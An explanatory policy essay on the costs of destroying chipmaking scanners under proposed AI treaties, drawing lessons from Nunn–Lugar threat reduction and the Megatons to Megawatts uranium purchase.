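# Who would pay to scrap chipmaking scanners: lessons from Cooperative Threat Reduction and other funded destruction programmes

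## Why anyone would scrap a chipmaking scanner, and what there would be to pay for

A lithography scanner is a machine that projects circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, the thin discs from which manufacturers cut computer chips. Every advanced chip, including the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), passes through scanners dozens of times. People who want an international treaty to slow or halt AI development have therefore taken an interest in chip factories, and at least one has called on governments to dismantle the most advanced factories. That would mean destroying machines that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars each and mostly belong to private companies, and somebody would have to bear the loss.

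Governments have paid for destruction before. The best-known case is Cooperative Threat Reduction, a US programme begun in 1991 to secure and destroy weapons of the former Soviet Union, also known as Nunn–Lugar after its two Senate sponsors. Governments have also paid chemical plants to stop making substances that damage the ozone layer, and telephone companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese firm Huawei. How well these cases apply to scanners depends a good deal on what a scanner's owner would lose.

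### How a scanner works, and who owns one

A chip factory, or fab, builds each chip as a stack of patterned layers. To pattern a layer, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and loads it into a scanner. The scanner shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer, or reflects light off the mask in the newest machines. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image, usually to a quarter of its size, and the scanner moves the mask and wafer in step so that a narrow band of light sweeps across one small rectangle of the wafer, then the next. Other tools develop the film, etch the pattern into the material underneath and add new material, and the wafer goes back to a scanner for the next layer.

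How fine a pattern the scanner can print depends mainly on the wavelength of its light. Engineers use the rule

smallest printable line ≈ k × wavelength ÷ NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k, which reflects the fab's skill with films and masks, rarely falls below about 0.3 in production. The best of the older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre, and an NA of 1.35, which gives lines of about 43 nanometres. Most of the newest use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) at 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, and reach about 12. AI processors need the finer lines because their speed comes from packing tens of billions of transistors onto one piece of silicon.

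A fab can get below the DUV limit by printing a single layer in several passes. Chinese fabs, which cannot buy EUV machines, do this, although it takes more scanner time per wafer and spoils more chips. A treaty that scrapped only EUV scanners would therefore make advanced chips slower and more expensive to produce, but would not quite end their production.

ASML of the Netherlands makes all the EUV scanners on the market and shares the DUV market mainly with Nikon and Canon of Japan. EUV machines also have few buyers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced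 logic chips (the main processors), and that only two or three plants run the process behind most AI chips. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory used beside those processors. DUV scanners are far more widespread, in fabs across Asia, Europe and the United States. A new DUV machine costs tens of millions of dollars and a new EUV machine hundreds of millions.

Nothing in a scanner is specific to AI. A fab can switch from printing AI processors to printing phone processors on the same production process by loading a different set of masks. Most car chips are made on DUV machines, many of them of types that can also print layers of an AI chip. Scanners are therefore dual-use equipment, with a lawful civilian use and a use that a treaty might restrict, and inspecting the machine itself will not show which use it is put to. Finished chips are easier to sort because, as Scher and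 colleagues point out, an AI chip can be recognised by its large memory and its blocks of circuitry for multiplying matrices. Their definition of "AI chip manufacturing equipment" lists lithography alongside etching, testing and packaging tools and leaves the details to an annex. The cost of a scrapping programme would depend mostly on whether that annex covered only EUV machines or also some types of DUV machine.

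### Why inspection might not be enough

Most treaty proposals would leave scanners running and monitor what fabs produce. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the fab to a declared data centre. Any fab they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the treaty's governing council, at first the United States and China, could cap the world's yearly output. None of the draft's articles on chip production requires anyone to destroy a scanner. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the enforcement policies in eight proposals, including this one. Two of the eight would put export controls on fab equipment and three would send inspectors into fabs. None of their categories covers destroying equipment.

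The argument for going further starts from how easily chips disappear once they leave the fab. Koopmanschap and Barten reckon that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors, a common yardstick, because of its cooling plant. A centre with a hundredth of that power fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and looks unremarkable. Researchers have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can at present build a secret fab able to make frontier AI chips, because the plant would have to be too large and complex. If it keeps getting cheaper to train a dangerous system, as they expect, chipmaking equipment will stay findable for longer than the chips.

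An AI chip lasts a few years, but a fab keeps making new ones for many years. Scher and colleagues worry in particular about a country that joins the treaty, builds up its chip industry and then withdraws. They estimate that if the world decommissioned its existing chips and the supply chain behind them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to intervene. If the hardware were still in place, others might have little warning.

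Treaties also lapse. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a summary of a rival plan, gives two arms-control precedents: the START agreements between the United States and Russia, which held for a few decades and expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Alexander uses them to argue for getting what one wants from an AI deal within a decade or two. They support scrapping equally well, because a monitored scanner, unlike a dismantled one, can return to unrestricted work the day the inspectors leave.

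Scher and colleagues acknowledge this argument but don't accept it. They think strong verification, with the political will to enforce it, would be enough, and they doubt that a longer warning time is worth giving up the harmless uses of AI chips. If monitoring proved impossible, their fallback would be a ban on all new AI chips, with inspectors checking that fabs had closed or made only other products. Scrapping scanners also does nothing about the millions of chips already in use, which would run until they wore out. The case for scrapping is therefore strongest where a government expects the agreement to fail or the inspectors to miss violations.

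### Who would pay, according to the proposals

The clearest call for scrapping comes from the AI safety researcher David Krueger. In an April 2026 blog post, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, Krueger (2026) wants governments to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that build them, under an international commitment that lets countries check on one another. Krueger notes that the main links in the chain lie in the United States or in Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany, which are friendly to it. The post's one sentence on payment suggests government buyouts to compensate the companies, and buybacks for people who hand in unaccounted-for chips, "perhaps with a big mark-up". The post gives no figures and does not say which government would pay for a fab in another country.

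Krueger argues that the public would lose little, because phones and laptops have hardly improved in recent years and going back to the hardware of a decade ago would mainly mean losing AI. That is defensible as a claim about quality. But today's phone processors are made on the same EUV lines as AI chips, so someone would have to move their production to older machines that are already in use, and the post leaves out that cost.

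Scher and colleagues discuss money only briefly. Members of the governing council would fund the treaty's regular budget through assessed contributions, and that budget would presumably cover the inspectors. Owners of AI chips that reach the end of their use would have to destroy them under supervision and obtain a certificate, and could not salvage or resell the parts without permission. The article that requires this provides no payment for it. The notes mention that the United States could gather chips into monitored sites under the Takings Clause of its constitution, which lets the government take private property for public use if it pays the owner. This applies to chips rather than scanners, and the draft would leave most chips in private hands anyway.

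The rival plan that Alexander summarises is *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Under it, the United States and China put auditors into each other's data centres and into the chip factories, and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to 2040. The factories keep working. The payments that Astral Codex Ten describes go to citizens, who receive a dividend from the wealth that AI creates, and to states that accept the rules, which get data centres on their territory and a share of future gains. The plan involves destruction only as a threat. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, each of the two powers could wreck the other's computing hardware if it accepted the loss of its own. The AI Futures Project also keeps a much longer halt, Plan S, as an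 option that might even be better than Plan A. Dismantling chip production would fit more naturally there, but the summaries of the plan don't discuss how to pay for it.

Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately assess only technical feasibility, and warn that legal and commercial obstacles may become a problem before technical ones do. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the cost of scrapping the world's scanners, or even a single one.

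### Four things a payment can cover

An owner who gives up equipment can ask to be paid for four things, and programmes that look alike often pay for different ones. Destruction cost covers dismantling the equipment, disposing of it and cleaning up. Asset value is what the equipment is worth, measured by the owner's books, its resale price or the price of a replacement, and these three figures can differ widely. Lost earnings are the profit or service the owner gives up when the equipment stops working. Verification cost covers the inspectors and records needed to prove the equipment was destroyed.

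This example uses invented figures to compare a missile that a state has already agreed to give up with a factory machine in daily use. Cutting up the missile costs $1 million, and the inspectors cost another $0.1 million. The missile earns nothing and has no resale value, since nobody may lawfully buy it. Scrapping it may even save the owner money on guards and maintenance.

The machine cost $10 million five years ago and will run for five more, so the books show it at $5 million. After materials, power and wages it brings in $4 million a year. Future money is worth less than money today, and at a discount rate of 10 percent a year the remaining five years are worth

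4 × (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³ + 1/1.1⁴ + 1/1.1⁵) ≈ $15.2 million.

The $15.2 million in lost earnings already includes the $5 million book value, because the owner recovers the machine's purchase price from what it earns. An owner who claimed both sums would count the $5 million twice. The earnings lost beyond book value come to $10.2 million.

| What the payment covers ($ million) | Missile | Factory machine |
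|---|---|---|
| Destruction cost | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Asset value (resale for the missile, books for the machine) | 0 | 5.0 |
| Lost earnings beyond asset value | 0 | 10.2 |
| Verification cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.1 | 15.5 |

Paying to cut up the missile covers nearly all of the state's loss, whereas paying to scrap the scanner covers little more than 1 percent of the factory owner's. Counting the missile's lost earnings as zero assumes that the state no longer wants the protection the weapon gave it. If the state still wanted that protection, no scrapping budget would compensate for losing it.

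The figure for the machine also depends on the owner being unable to buy another. If a fire destroyed it, the owner would order a new one and lose only its price and the earnings missed in the meantime. If a treaty banned the machine, the owner would lose all its future earnings. For scanners, those earnings are unusually high at the moment. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that chip manufacturing is becoming the binding limit on AI companies' expansion, in a year when five of the largest technology firms plan to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects, most of it for AI.

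A treaty can also impose some of these losses without scrapping anything. The yearly production cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues would leave scanners idle and cost their owners earnings. The draft would also require the whole governing council to consent to any sale of chipmaking equipment between member states, which would lower resale prices.

### Compensation, buyback and credit

A payment can also be either compensation or a buyback. Compensation is payment to an owner for a loss that a rule imposes. The owner has no choice about the equipment, but may have some say over the amount. A buyback is a programme that buys equipment in order to destroy it. It normally depends on a willing seller, so the price has to match what the equipment is worth to its owner, which for a working machine is based on its earnings, not its scrap value. Krueger's mark-up for surrendered chips shows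 the usual danger. If a government pays more than the market does, people will buy chips in order to hand them in, and the programme will end up funding purchases of the chips it wants to remove.

A credit is value in a form other than cash, such as fuel, debt relief or a right to produce. Credits suit states better than companies, and the AI proposals already rely on them. *AI 2040* promises data centres to cooperating countries. Scher and colleagues would let countries that join their treaty go on making and owning AI chips under supervision, which they count as a reason to join. A treaty that scrapped the scanners would remove that reward and need a substitute, above all for Taiwan, where TSMC does most of its manufacturing. Taiwan's disputed status would also prevent it from simply signing the treaty and collecting payment. Scher and colleagues suggest a side arrangement like the one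 under which international inspectors already visit its nuclear sites, and any payment would need a similar arrangement.

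## Nunn–Lugar: the United States pays to destroy Soviet missiles, silos and bombers

Cooperative Threat Reduction paid to destroy weapons much like the missile in the worked example, and most of the destruction money was spent on the work itself. The programme ran in Russia for more than twenty years, long enough for most of the problems a payer can have with an owner to come up.

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, four months after a failed coup by hardliners in Moscow, leaving parts of its long-range nuclear force in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (Nikitin and Woolf, 2014), a Congressional Research Service report, counts more than 11,000 warheads on nearly 1,400 land-based intercontinental missiles, 940 submarine-launched missiles and 162 heavy bombers. The 43rd Rocket Army, spread across Ukraine and Belarus, had more warheads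 than the strategic forces of Britain, France and China combined, according to the programme's official history, *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan, 2014).

American senators feared that somebody would steal, sell or use a weapon while nobody was firmly in charge. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (2016), the Pentagon body that runs the programme, Ash Carter, an analyst who later became Secretary of Defense, gave Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar a report on the danger and possible remedies in November 1991. They attached an amendment to a bill on a European arms treaty. The amendment let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its 1992 budget on helping the Soviet Union and its successors to destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons, to transport, store and safeguard weapons on their way to destruction, and to set up checks against their spread. Nunn told the Senate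 that the world was about to see either the greatest destruction of nuclear weapons in history or the greatest proliferation.

The programme rested on START, the treaty the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991 to cap each side's long-range missiles, bombers and warheads. By 1994 Russia had agreed to cut its forces to the START limits, and the other three countries had agreed to give up nuclear weapons. Nikitin and Woolf write that American promises of money and technical help made it easier to win those agreements. The recipients had therefore already accepted the loss of the weapons when the work began, but they lacked the means to carry it out. Harahan describes the United States responding to specific requests from each country.

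### How a job worked

In 1992 the Pentagon mostly bought and shipped equipment such as cranes, cutting tools and vehicles. Over the next decade it moved to hiring American firms to do the dismantling. The fullest account of how this worked is *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. The projects it covers include the destruction of Russia's SS-24, a nuclear missile that travelled by rail.

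Such a job started with an umbrella agreement between the two governments. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed the Russian one in June 1992. It gave American staff legal protection, shielded the United States from liability and exempted the aid from Russian taxes. Under it, the Pentagon and the ministry or agency in charge signed an implementing agreement that set out the type and amount of aid for one class of projects. They amended that agreement to add each new round of money. Negotiations could be slow. Russia took more than 18 months to sign an agreement on transporting and guarding warheads, because it did not want to reveal the location of storage sites it planned to close.

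Since 2003 the parties have also signed a joint plan for each project that lists what each side must do. In the plan for one type of Russian missile, the Pentagon agreed to design and build storage for the missiles, and Russia agreed to supply a delivery schedule. If either side failed to do its part, the other could stop the work.

The Pentagon then had to give Congress 15 days' notice before committing the money. It awarded the contract under ordinary federal purchasing rules, and from 2001 the winner was usually one of five large American engineering firms, including Bechtel and Raytheon. These prime contractors hired subcontractors, and some of the firms working in Russia were Russian. The SS-24 project managers aimed to destroy the last missile by March 2008, or by August 2008 at the latest. They also had to follow the arms treaties' rules for destroying missiles so that each one would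 count as eliminated.

American contracting rules required the recipient to let Pentagon staff check that equipment was working and in use for its stated purpose. Contractors sent monthly written reports, and project managers visited the sites. The Pentagon also had to account to Congress each year for the aid it had given, although its report for 1997 arrived 16 months late. The US government paid the contractors. Under rules it adopted in 2003, it committed money for the next phase of a project only after a senior official had approved the previous one.

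Russia therefore had its missiles dismantled, and sometimes received a building or some machinery, but was not paid for what the missiles had been worth. In the terms of the worked example, the United States covered much of the destruction cost and the verification cost, but not asset value or lost earnings. Russia and Ukraine did receive value for some assets, such as uranium and a number of bombers, under separate deals.

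The dismantling work included one small buyback. Ukraine held 160 rocket motors from its own SS-24s, and for years it could not agree with the United States on how to destroy them. The Pentagon stopped one project in 2003 because it considered the method Ukraine wanted too risky. Ukraine eventually built a plant at its own expense to wash the propellant out with water. The United States paid to store the motors safely, and it bought the casings only after Ukraine had done the dangerous work of emptying them.

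Individuals came closer than governments to being compensated for lost earnings. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the programme provided civilian work for more than 22,000 former weapons scientists, whose knowledge it could not destroy.

### What it cost and what it destroyed

By one account the programme spent more than $10 billion over its first 25 years, or about $400 million a year. That must be the Pentagon's share alone, since the Department of Energy separately received about $6.4 billion between 1993 and 2014 to secure nuclear material. The United States spent about $1.65 billion on all such programmes in 2013, including those of the State Department and Homeland Security. The Pentagon's yearly figures follow.

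| Fiscal year | Pentagon budget for Cooperative Threat Reduction |
|---|---|
| 1992 | up to $400 million |
| 1992–2005, total | more than $5 billion |
| 2014 | about $500 million |
| 2015 (request) | $365 million |
| 2026 | $283 million |
| 2027 (request) | $221 million |

Destroying missiles, silos, bombers and submarines took more than half the money in the early years and much less later. In the decade or so before 2013, Congress usually provided between $50 million and $70 million a year for this work.

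Senator Lugar liked to cite a running tally of the programme's results. The last edition, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), lists results as of 31 May 2013, shortly before the agreement with Russia expired.

| | Held in about 1994 | Destroyed by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
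| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Heavy bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Launch tubes on submarines | 728 | 492 | 612 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles | 906 | 906 | 906 |

The scorecard also lists 7,616 of 13,300 warheads as "deactivated", which means they lost the missiles and bombers that would have carried them. Dismantling the warheads themselves remained Russia's responsibility.

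None of the official accounts gives a price per missile or silo, but the sources allow a rough average. Nikitin and Woolf estimate that between 1993 and 2014 Congress appropriated $1,774 million for eliminating long-range weapons in Russia, $593 million in Ukraine, $65 million in Kazakhstan and $3 million in Belarus, about $2,435 million in all. Leaving aside the air-to-surface missiles, the table contains 2,996 destroyed items, so

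$2,435 million ÷ 2,996 ≈ $0.8 million per item.

Counting the air-to-surface missiles brings the average down to about $0.6 million. Costs vary widely around both averages, because a nuclear submarine costs far more to take apart than a missile. Both averages also leave out whatever the recipients spent themselves. The total probably includes money for projects that destroyed nothing, two of which cost almost $200 million between them. The averages are therefore rough, but a new EUV scanner costs well over a hundred times as much as the United States paid, on average, to get rid of one of these items.

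It is harder to judge how many of these weapons were destroyed because of the programme. START obliged Russia to remove many of them whether or not anyone helped. Without the aid, Russia might have removed them more slowly, or left missiles in their silos with poorly paid guards, but no one can measure the difference. The programme's effect is clearer in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, three new states that gave up nuclear weapons under a bargain that included the promise of help.

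### The conditions Congress attached

Congress never handed the money over on trust. GAO counted 25 pieces of legislation between 1992 and 2004 that governed the programme. The most important rule dated from the first law and said that the President had to certify, before any money went out, that the recipient was committed to reducing its arsenal. In its amended form this covered six commitments. A recipient had to

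- make a substantial investment of its own resources in dismantling or destroying weapons;
- forgo any military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs;
- forgo using parts of destroyed nuclear weapons in new ones;
- make it easier for the United States to verify the destruction;
- comply with all relevant arms-control agreements;
- observe internationally recognised human rights.

On paper, the first condition made recipients share the programme's cost, but it put no number on "substantial", and the President only had to certify a commitment. In practice recipients did contribute, with Russian teams sharing the dismantling work with American ones and Ukraine paying for its propellant plant. Congress was evidently not satisfied with what recipients were paying, because its defence act for fiscal year 2000 ordered the Pentagon to report on its strategy for getting them to pay more.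 In 2002 the Group of Eight, which then included Russia, agreed to raise up to $20 billion over ten years for work like the programme's, beginning with Russia. The United States promised half, and Russia promised $2 billion.

Congress also barred spending the money on housing for serving or retired soldiers, retraining, environmental cleanup at military sites, and the destruction of conventional weapons. Recipient states therefore had to pay for housing and retraining themselves, which are among the main costs of disbanding a rocket division.

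Pentagon officials told GAO that checking compliance with the programme's conditions could delay projects. In February 2005 Senator Lugar introduced a bill to abolish the programme's certification requirement.

### Two projects that destroyed nothing

In 1993 Russia asked for help with heptyl, a liquid rocket fuel that its crews were draining from missiles due for destruction under the arms treaties. Russian officials said their storage tanks were full. Pentagon officials recalled them also saying that the fuel was no use to Russia's commercial space programme. The United States agreed to build a disposal plant at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The work took ten years and cost more than $95 million. In January 2002, when the plant was almost ready for testing, officials from the Russian space agency disclosed that nearly all the heptyl had gone to the commercial space programme. A year later the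 Pentagon approved dismantling the plant for salvage.

The Pentagon's inspector general, whose findings GAO relied on, attributed the loss largely to the implementing agreement. It did not require Russia to supply any heptyl, and it did not give Americans access to the storage sites to measure how much was there. American officials had trusted Russia on both points. They had also never listed Russia using the fuel for something else as a risk to the project.

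Unlike a missile, heptyl had a lawful civilian use, and a government launching satellites for paying customers could put it to that use at any time. The United States was offering to destroy the fuel for free, which helps only an owner with more fuel than it needs. Owners of dual-use equipment usually still need it. The plant stood idle less because of bad faith than because the owner's best option changed over ten years and nothing in the agreement held it to the old one.

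The other project concerned solid-fuel rocket motors. In the early 1990s Russia asked for a plant to destroy them, which was first planned for the city of Perm. Residents objected on environmental grounds, so in 1998 the project moved to Votkinsk, where residents also objected. The Pentagon's contractor continued designing the plant. Russian officials promised in July 2002 that land would be available by September, but in January 2003 they wrote that the regional government had refused the permit. By then the United States had spent almost $100 million on the design, and construction never began.

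Again the problem lay in the agreement, which did not make Russia responsible for obtaining the land. The project managers did not record the land as a risk until April 2002, after years of protests. The Pentagon made matters worse by buying all the design and construction under a single contract, with no point at which it could stop when costs rose and dates slipped.

Both projects had suffered from a gap in Pentagon oversight. A 1994 plan put the acquisition office in charge of monitoring costs and schedules, but key posts there were vacant from 1998 to 2003. The policy office filled in, but its staff, according to their own director, did not know the purchasing rules and lacked the technical expertise.

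The two losses together came to about 4 percent of the money that Congress had authorised by 2005. That is a tolerable rate for construction in a foreign country's weapons complex, but other projects shared the causes of the failures, and from 2003 the Pentagon changed how it ran all of them. It filled the empty posts and gave each project one senior official who reviewed its cost, schedule and results and could refuse to let it continue. Managers split projects into three phases and wrote down in advance the conditions for starting the next one. The joint plans turned assumptions about what Russia would do into written commitments, and officials from both sides met twice a year to review them. In 2004 the Pentagon used its new power to halt new construction at a chemical weapons plant for about three months, until Russia dropped demands for changes to a boiler house.

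Congress added its own rules in the defence act for fiscal year 2004, which restricted construction money until the necessary permits were in hand, required on-site managers, and called for a certification about how recipients would use the facilities the programme built. These rules address the Votkinsk and heptyl failures almost point by point.

The evidence that the reforms worked is weaker than the evidence of what had gone wrong. GAO interviewed 30 officials who ran the programme, and 24 of them thought the new framework had improved it, but they had just introduced that framework and could be expected to say so. By June 2005 the Pentagon had completed 77 projects and had not formally evaluated any of them after completion. GAO recommended that it start doing so, and the Pentagon agreed, as it had broadly agreed to a similar recommendation in 2001.

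GAO also stressed that no control could remove the payer's dependence on the owner. Its strongest example is a storehouse at Mayak, in the Urals, for nuclear material from dismantled Russian warheads. The Pentagon finished it in December 2003 at a cost of about $335 million and handed it to Russia. After more than ten years of talks, Russia had still not signed an agreement that would let Americans see what went into it. GAO had first raised the problem in 1994, when the United States still held most of the money. By 2005 the United States had no money left to withhold and no reasonable assurance that Russia would not remove the material and reuse it.

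### Did the aid pay for new weapons?

An obvious objection to the programme is that it could free Russian money for other uses, including new missiles. Russia had promised to destroy the old ones, so if the United States paid for the work, Russia's defence ministry didn't have to. Sending cranes and contractors instead of cash does not answer this objection, because the ministry still saves what it would have spent on them.

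How strong the objection is depends on what Russia would have spent without the aid. Suppose a job costs $10 million and Russia would have spent $3 million on part of it without the aid. If the United States pays the full $10 million, the aid frees $3 million for other uses and buys $7 million of destruction that would not otherwise have happened. If Russia would have spent nothing, the aid frees no money.

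In the 1990s the second case was probably closer to the truth. According to Nikitin and Woolf, Russia lacked the money and political will to secure its nuclear weapons on its own when it signed the umbrella agreement. Harahan records that Russian requests for help rose after the rouble collapsed in 1998. American spending on eliminating Russia's long-range weapons averaged about $80 million a year from 1993 to 2014, which would not have paid for much rearmament even if Russia had saved every dollar of it.

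Congress had also tried to block the most direct routes. It forbade spending on officers' housing, which would have relieved the Russian defence budget at once. The certification rules required recipients not to modernise beyond their legitimate needs or recycle parts of old warheads. These rules gave limited protection, because the recipient and the United States could disagree about what was legitimate, and an American president who wanted the programme to continue had a strong incentive to certify. The treaty ceilings gave better protection. While START was in force, Russia could use spare money to build newer missiles, but it could not exceed the agreed number, whoever had paid for the scrapping.

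The objection grew stronger as Russia grew richer. President George W. Bush doubled the funding for threat reduction after the attacks of September 2001, according to Russia Matters, a website on US–Russian relations, and the work went on for another decade while Russia's finances recovered. By 2012 Russia could pay for many of the projects itself, and some observers thought it was more than willing to. A country in that position would have spent a good deal of its own money on the projects without help, so by then the aid was freeing much more Russian money for other uses. The conditions Congress wrote in the 1990s included no point at which the recipient should take over the payments.

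### Why Russia ended the arrangement

In mid-2012 the United States proposed extending the umbrella agreement, due to expire in June 2013, on largely the same terms as in 1992. Russia declined in October. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022) quotes a statement in which Russian officials said the American plan was "not consistent with our ideas" of how future cooperation should work.

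Nikitin and Woolf give several reasons. Russia no longer needed the money, and was prepared to lose it to keep American contractors out of sensitive military sites. Russian officials also thought the terms unfair, because Americans could visit Russian facilities and forces while Russians had no similar right in the United States. Some American analysts sympathised, and thought Russia could reasonably expect to be a partner after twenty years of receiving aid. But the Pentagon's own contracting rules required access wherever its equipment was in use, so it could not keep paying without inspecting.

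Three days before the old agreement lapsed, the two governments moved what work they could into a narrower one, built on a 2003 framework for nuclear clean-up in Russia. Work on securing nuclear material continued under it, but Russia's defence ministry did not take part, and American help with missiles, bombers and chemical weapons stopped. By the scorecard's targets, 362 intercontinental missiles, 154 silos and 162 mobile launchers still had to be destroyed, and Russia took over the job and the cost. The United States could still monitor Russia's deployed forces under New START, the 2010 treaty, regardless of who paid for the destruction. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the remaining cooperation inside Russia was suspended.

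The United States had the right to visit dismantling sites because it was paying for the work, and it lost that right when Russia no longer wanted the money. A chip company with full order books could do from the start what Russia did in 2012 and refuse both the payment and the inspectors, unless a law or treaty required it to accept them.

### The programme today

In the early 2000s Congress began to let the programme work outside the former Soviet Union, and in 2008 it lifted the geographical limits. As the missile work ran down, the Pentagon turned to helping other governments guard dangerous material. The programme now works in more than 30 countries, mostly on the safety of laboratories that handle deadly germs and on border controls meant to catch smuggled weapons. It now destroys weapons only occasionally, and the main cases have been the chemical arsenals of Libya and Syria.

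Such projects leave buildings and equipment with the host country, which creates risks similar to those at Mayak. In 2014 Russia seized two Ukrainian laboratories that the programme had upgraded, and Ukraine has been unable to regain access to them.

Congress provided $282.8 million for Cooperative Threat Reduction in fiscal year 2026, under an act signed on 3 February (Office of Management and Budget, 2026). For 2027 the administration has requested $221.3 million, a cut of 22 percent. The Department of War's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book* attributes the cut to new defence priorities and a desire for allies to carry more of the burden. The request is a little over half of what Congress first allowed for 1992, before adjusting for inflation. It has to cover biological, chemical, nuclear and border work around the world, as well as the destruction of any weapons that a government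 decides to give up.

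## Uranium and plutonium: buying the material and replacing the reactors

Most of the hardware that Nunn–Lugar paid to cut up had no buyer and no peacetime use, but some of what the Soviet armed forces left behind was still valuable. The warheads contained uranium that power stations could use as fuel, some of the bombers could still fly, and three old reactors in Siberia heated nearby cities while making plutonium for weapons. The owners wanted compensation for what they were giving up as well as help with the demolition.

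### What a warhead's uranium was worth

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that splits easily and releases energy. Most power stations need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and weapons need more than 90 percent. Enrichment is slow and expensive, but a plant can easily reverse it by mixing weapons uranium with less enriched uranium. Nobody can make a bomb from the mixture without enriching it again, yet it works as well as any other reactor fuel, so the uranium keeps most of its commercial value.

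In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium, a deal often called Megatons to Megawatts. The buyer was the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which the US government owned until 1998. According to the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, the contract followed in 1994 and ran to 2013. Russian plants, including one at Seversk in Siberia, diluted the uranium to about 4.4 percent uranium-235 before shipping it.

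The contract borrowed its price formula from the civilian market, where enriched uranium has two ingredients with separate prices. One is the natural uranium that a producer would have had to start with, and the other is the enrichment effort, measured in "separative work units". A kilogram of fuel at 4.4 percent takes about 9.98 kilograms of natural uranium and 6.04 units of work, if the plant leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste. The opening prices were $28.50 per kilogram of natural uranium and $82.10 per unit of work, so a kilogram of fuel cost

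(9.98 × $28.50) + (6.04 × $82.10) ≈ $284 + $496 = $780.

Each kilogram of weapons uranium made roughly 30 kilograms of fuel, so the full 500 tonnes would make about 15,000 tonnes, worth some $11.7 billion. That fits Bellona's figure of $12 billion for the whole deal, of which about $4 billion was for the natural uranium. The formula did not include what the warheads had cost to build or how much the United States wanted them gone.

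### Who wanted the natural uranium?

The $284 natural uranium component caused most of the trouble. Power companies usually buy their own natural uranium and pay a firm like USEC only to enrich it. When USEC supplied a customer with Russian fuel, it kept the natural uranium the customer had handed over, but had little use for so much of it. Russia could not easily sell the surplus in America either. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ukraine Nuclear Fuel Cycle Chronology* (2005) cites a 1994 interview with Nikolai Steinberg, who thought US anti-dumping law effectively kept Russia from selling large amounts of uranium in the United States.

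USEC therefore paid for the enrichment work on delivery and put off paying for the natural uranium. In 1996 Congress changed the arrangement so that Russia received an equal quantity of natural uranium and could sell it in the United States within yearly quotas. Two years later the government privatised USEC and gave it large uranium stocks to sell, which helped push the price down, and Russia stopped shipping. Deliveries resumed in 1999, after the US government had bought two years' worth of the unsold natural uranium for $325 million and three Western companies had taken options on much of the future supply.

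The price of enrichment caused a separate dispute. The two sides at first renegotiated it, then fixed it for the five years to 2001. Market prices fell during that period, and USEC, which by then had shareholders, objected to paying Russia more than the market rate. From 2003 the price followed a market index, less a discount, which protected USEC's margin and gave Russia a share in any later rise.

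Prices rose during the programme. Russia had earned $5.3 billion by the midpoint, according to Bellona, and $17 billion by the end, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2014). The second half therefore brought in more than twice as much as the first for about the same quantity of uranium. Sputnik equates the 500 tonnes with about 20,000 warheads, so the average payment was about $850,000 per warhead.

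American taxpayers paid little of this because USEC resold the fuel to power companies, whose customers covered the cost in their electricity bills and would have paid for fuel anyway. The fuel supplied about 10 percent of US electricity, according to an oral history from the Columbia Climate School. The largest direct subsidy was the $325 million purchase, about 2 percent of what Russia earned, and the government received uranium in return. The deal also did less visible harm to the US enrichment industry. USEC came to rely on Russia for about half its supply, and in 2001 it stopped enriching at one of its two plants.

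The money also came without the conditions that Congress attached to Nunn–Lugar aid. Bellona reports that in 2004 only 16 percent of the proceeds went to safety at nuclear sites, while 41 percent went to building nuclear facilities outside Russia and 29 percent to unspecified expenses. This is normal for a sale, because a buyer who pays the market price has no say in how the seller spends the money. A payer who wants a say would have to offer more than the market price.

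A similar deal would be hard to arrange for scanners. The uranium deal worked because dilution removed the use the United States feared and kept the use a power company would pay for. Nobody knows how to separate a scanner's uses this way, so an owner who keeps the civilian value also keeps the restricted capability. Scrapping destroys both and leaves no product like reactor fuel to sell.

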